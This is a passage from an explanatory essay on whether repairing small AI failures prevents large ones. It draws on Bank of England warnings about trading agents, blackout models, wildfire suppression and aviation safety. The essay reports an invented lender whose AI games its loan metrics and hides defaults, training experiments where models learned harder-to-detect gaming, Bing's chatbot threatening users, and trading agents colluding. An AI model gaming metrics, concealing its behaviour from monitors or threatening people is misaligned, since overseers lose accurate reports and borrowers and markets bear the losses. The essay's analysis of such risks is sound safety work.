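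Breeden also thought that relying on a human to approve everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic. The 2010 crash supports this, since the 15 seconds before the pause were too short for a committee to meet. Her other suggestions were for regulators to act before a crisis, by testing whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough or asking whether the agents' objectives could include public goals such as stability. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulated markets to find out which design features of agents lead to herding.

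Other officials made related points in the autumn. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and leave markets short of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

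The committee's November assessment then described a danger much like the one in 2010. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee said that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if each system did what its owner intended. The committee thought agents had only limited use in critical financial functions so far, and wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

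In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, 80 percent of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, according to Business Quarter. Forty-six percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and they described their own practices.

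Their dependence on suppliers is more advanced. According to ifeng.com, the same firms got 53 percent of their most important AI systems from outside companies, and 24 percent of the firms said they understood these systems in depth. Most relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A firm that keeps a human in charge of every trade could still be using the same faulty risk estimates as its competitors, which is closer to August 2007 than to the flash crash.

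The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also describes a current case of crowding that has little to do with AI. Hedge funds in several countries have borrowed heavily to make similar trades in government bonds. Market participants had told the Bank that some of these funds had been reducing their positions and that this had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Effects on other markets had been limited. In a severe crisis, the report warns, the same process could amplify price movements and pass the stress back to the banks that lend to the funds. The report also says that recent incidents illustrated how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and the dynamics among many of them.

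In a market full of such agents, a circuit breaker stops buyers and sellers alike, while a kill switch for one faulty model removes only the agents that run on it. If those agents have been doing much of the buying, the market may lose its buyers when it most needs them, as Khandani and Lo think it did on August 8, 2007. A regulator with a kill switch would therefore need to know beforehand how much of the market depends on each model, and might have to pause trading before using the switch.

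## Whether fixing small failures prevents large ones

A circuit breaker or kill switch can stop a failure under way, but someone still has to repair its cause. The hope that faster AI will fail early, while the damage is small, depends on that repair, which can go wrong in two ways.

A repair can hide the symptom, as when the invented lender limits payment holidays and its AI switches to refinancing.

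A successful repair can also tempt people to run the system closer to its limits. Suppose the lender does stop the gaming. It holds $20 million in reserve against $200 million of loans, and after three quiet years its owners take out $12 million. A recession then causes $12 million in losses. The original reserve would have covered them, but the remaining $8 million doesn't, and the lender goes bankrupt. Auditing the loans wouldn't have helped, because nobody was hiding anything. In either case, there may be no medium-sized failure to warn people, as Christiano feared.

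### Small blackouts and large ones

Engineers have studied the second danger most closely in electricity grids. When a heavily loaded power line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, describe a simple model with 1,000 identical components. Each starts with a random load and fails if its load exceeds 1, and each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on every other component. The result depends heavily on the average starting load:

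| Average load | Further failures that each failure causes at first | Chance that nothing fails | Large cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Extremely rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Uncommon, but of every size |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail |

An average load of 0.8 is the critical point. Running the system only an eighth harder than that makes total failure the usual outcome.

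Dobson and colleagues suggest that real grids drift towards such a point. In their account, electricity demand grows by about 2 percent a year and uses up spare capacity, while blackouts prompt engineers to upgrade the lines involved, which restores some of it. The less spare capacity a grid has, the more blackouts and upgrades it has, so the two pressures balance near the critical point. Physicists call this process self-organized criticality.

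Their OPA simulation combines fast cascades with this slow adjustment. Demand rises a little each round, and after a blackout the lines involved get slightly higher limits. The researchers then let the simulated operators prevent overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded. On a test grid with 118 nodes, this made small blackouts rarer, but once the grid had readjusted, large blackouts were more frequent than before.

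In the simulation, only blackouts lead to line upgrades, so preventing small blackouts also prevents upgrades. The result might disappear if engineers upgraded lines whenever loads got too high. Dobson and colleagues say that engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less intensely than to real ones. How much risk builds up therefore depends partly on how strongly people respond to near misses.

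### How well the blackout models fit

The theory predicts that blackout sizes follow a power law, so blackouts become rarer only slowly as size increases. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) tested this on records from 1984 to 2006. In the western grid, a blackout ten times as large was about a tenth as common. Large blackouts would be far rarer if sizes followed an exponential curve. On such a curve, if blackouts above 2,000 megawatts were a tenth as common as those above 1,000, those above 10,000 would be a billionth as common as those above 1,000.

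The power law fit the western data well. In the east, it fit the number of customers who lost power but not the amount of power lost. The researchers attribute this mismatch to a shortage of large blackouts in the data. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, analyzed records from the same years and also found strong support for a power law. They estimated that a once-in-a-century blackout would cut off 186,000 megawatts, three times as much as the blackout of August 2003, which affected 50 million people. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a local network, but acknowledges that extrapolating beyond the largest event so far is very uncertain.

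Hines and colleagues also found that large US blackouts had not become less frequent over the period, even after adjusting for growth in demand and population. Utilities spent those years investigating blackouts and repairing their causes, so the finding casts doubt on the idea that such repairs gradually make large blackouts rarer.

However, a power law can arise without stored-up risk. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) says there isn't enough statistical evidence that real grids are self-organized, and describes a model in which differences in how much power places use produce the pattern. Weather could also contribute to it. According to Hines and colleagues, the largest blackouts tend to come from either cascades or extreme natural events such as hurricanes and ice storms. Preventing small blackouts doesn't make those natural events more severe.

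A better test of the theory is whether one blackout influences later ones, as it should if it leads to upgrades. Carreras and colleagues measured this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 if past blackouts have no lasting influence and higher if the influence is positive. The exponent was 0.60 to 0.62 in the east, which indicates a mild effect, and 0.46 to 0.53 in the west, which is inconclusive. All three researchers also helped develop the theory.

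Data from Texas provide weaker support. *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) reports that extreme outages there between 2014 and 2022 were more common when the power-law exponent was near or below 1. But researchers estimate that exponent from the sizes of outages, so a cluster of huge outages could lower it regardless of what caused them.

OPA has also become more realistic. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues tested it on a detailed model of the western grid in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*. But even a perfect match with past blackouts wouldn't establish what would have happened if operators had prevented more of the small ones. Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to the balance they describe. Their result is a good reason to check whether a repair leads people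 to use up spare capacity, but weak evidence that repairs usually backfire.

### Putting out small fires

Dobson and colleagues compare their result to forest fires. If crews put out every small fire, brush builds up and trees grow closer together, so a fire that escapes is more likely to become huge. Fire ecologists widely accept this for the dry pine forests of the western United States, where frequent low fires once cleared the ground.

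Researchers disagree about whether putting out small fires leads to larger ones in California's shrublands. In 1983 the geographer Richard Minnich compared southern California with Baja California in Mexico, where authorities fought fires much less, and found that the Mexican fires were smaller. In 1999 Jon Keeley and colleagues examined California's own records and found that shrubland fires had not grown larger since 1910. They also found that large fires didn't depend on old, built-up vegetation. If strong winds can carry a fire through young shrubs as well as old ones, putting out small fires adds little to the risk of a large one later.

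Suppressing small failures is therefore most dangerous when they would have removed the conditions for a large one. The lender's payment holidays are dangerous in this way because each one only postpones a default.

### What past incidents leave out

People may also learn less about large failures from a record of small ones than they expect. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* for cyberattacks on financial firms whose AI agents share an underlying model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but their monograph is preliminary and represents only their own views.

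Their theorem assumes two types of attacker. Profit-seekers attack individual firms and do limited harm. With probability *p*, the attacker instead wants to cause damage and attacks the shared model, causing a catastrophic loss *L* that is larger than any loss from profit-seekers. The theorem concerns expected shortfall, which is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. If that share is no larger than *p*, expected shortfall is exactly *L*. If *p* is 1 percent, for example, the worst 1 percent of cases are all catastrophes, so their average loss is the same whether an ordinary attack costs a thousand dollars or a million.

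Nagaraj and Lee conclude that past incidents are a biased guide to the worst losses because they come mostly from attackers who avoid the shared model. They attribute this bias to attackers' incentives, not to having too few incidents, but the theorem alone doesn't establish that. If one attack in a hundred is catastrophic, a record of 100 attacks has a 37 percent chance of containing no catastrophe simply because the sample is small, while a record of 1,000 would almost certainly contain at least one.

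Another of their theorems supports the conclusion better. Attacking the shared model costs more than attacking one firm, but the harm grows with the number of firms that use it. An attacker who wants to do harm therefore switches to the shared model once the number of firms exceeds

*C*/(*wm*) + *v*/*m*

Here *C* is the extra cost of attacking the shared model (including the risk of retaliation), *w* is how much the attacker values each dollar of harm, *m* is the harm to each firm that uses the model, and *v* is the harm from attacking a single firm instead. Suppose *C* is $150 million, *m* is $1 million, *v* is $10 million and *w* is 1. The attacker switches to the shared model when 160 firms use it. If only 100 firms used the model during the years on record, the record contains no attack on the model by this attacker, no matter how many years it covers. An attacker with *w* = 10 would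 switch at 25 firms.

Both theorems require attackers who choose their targets. Nagaraj and Lee model accidents, such as faulty updates, separately as shocks that hit every agent at a rate unaffected by the firms' defenses. Proxy gaming by the lender's AI is closer to an accident, so the theorems don't show that its history is biased. That history could still mislead for other reasons, such as including loans too recent to have defaulted. The monograph's numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from real incidents.

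Another of their results is closer to the problem of hidden symptoms. An attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel defenders can monitor and one they can't, with diminishing returns in both. Suppose harm in each channel grows with the square root of effort, and the two channels start out equally rewarding. If better monitoring halves the return on the visible channel, the attacker increases the hidden channel's share of its effort from half to four fifths. Visible harm falls by 68 percent, hidden harm rises by 26 percent, and total harm falls by 21 percent.

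Monitoring is worthwhile in this example, but a defender who counts only visible harm will overestimate its benefit about threefold. The result also assumes that the attacker never gives up, which may be wrong for a criminal but is reasonable for a training process that keeps searching for reward. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that penalizing detected gaming during training reduced the gaming testers could see, but sometimes led models to game in ways harder to detect.

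### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that fixing small failures can prevent large ones. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death for airline passengers fell by a factor of about 39, from one death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

Part of the reason is that the industry learns from flights that nearly crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction to begin the approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents from pilots, air traffic controllers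 and others, and shared the lessons with names removed. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize people who promptly report an unintentional mistake.

Incident reporting doesn't account for all of aviation's safety gains, because engines, navigation and automatic warnings improved too. Large failures are also easier to prevent in aviation than in electricity grids, because one plane's crash doesn't overload the others and can't be mistaken for good performance.

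Regulators also control how airlines use up safety margins. US rules once kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport in case an engine failed. As engines became more reliable, regulators extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988 for airlines that could show their planes and maintenance were reliable. Airlines did use up some of the safety margin, but only as much as the evidence of reliability justified.

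AI deployment may lack several of these advantages:

- **Independent investigators.** The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate from both airlines and the regulator, can demand evidence by law, and often takes a year or more over a crash. The outside investigators who examined the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI.
- **Shared reporting.** A developer that discovers a new kind of gaming has commercial reasons to keep the details private. Rules that require reports only of serious incidents would miss most near misses.
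- **Slow design change.** Airlines fly the same type of plane for decades, so a lesson from one crash remains useful for years. AI developers may replace a model before anyone has finished investigating it.

Even in an industry as careful as aviation, a fault shared by copies of the same software can cause repeated disasters, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down. The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same problem in the same plane and landed safely. After the crash, the regulator ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, but the planes kept flying with the software uncorrected until the second crash.

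### Deciding what counts as a warning

Even a visible failure may not lead to a repair. The writer Gwern argues that whether a failure counts as a warning shot is a matter of interpretation. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. People who already worried about AI saw a warning, while others saw a funny bug that Microsoft could patch. Because the chatbot did little harm, anyone who wanted to could conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

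This is a serious objection to the view that early failures will keep AI safe, because that view depends on people acting on failures that did little damage. But an industry can make such failures harder for managers to explain away by deciding beforehand which events require a response. US airlines have to report an in-flight fire or a flight-control failure even if the plane lands safely and nobody is hurt. A lender could similarly commit to suspending its AI if an audit finds that more than 2 percent of the loans it records as current are bad.

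### When a repair makes the next failure smaller

In the worked model, the share of loans that are bad at exposure is *θ* + *rτ*: the visible trouble that alerts the lender, plus the speed of gaming times the outcome delay. For the original system that is 10 + 1 × 6, or 16 percent. Withdrawing a faulty version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, ends the current failure but doesn't by itself change any of these quantities for the next version. Other repairs do:

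| Effect of the repair | Bad loans at next exposure | Growth in lending that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming becomes half as fast | 13% | 23% |
| Gaming becomes half as fast, but *θ* doubles | 23% | None, since the failure is already larger |
| Outcomes appear in half the time | 13% | 23% |
| Better audits halve *θ* | 11% | 45% |

The repair therefore has to reduce the sum *θ* + *rτ*, and the lender must not then expand its use of the AI by more than the repair allows. If the lender halves the rate of gaming and then increases its lending by 50 percent, the next failure will involve more bad loans than the last.

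The repair also must not encourage lenders to depend more heavily on one another. If greater confidence raises the average number of further failures that each failure causes from 0.5 to 0.8, the average total, including the first, rises from two to five. None of the repairs in the table is large enough to offset that increase.

A lender could limit both risks by expanding in steps, as regulators did with twin-engine planes. Each step would have to last at least as long as loan outcomes take to appear, because until then the lender can't know whether the repair has worked.
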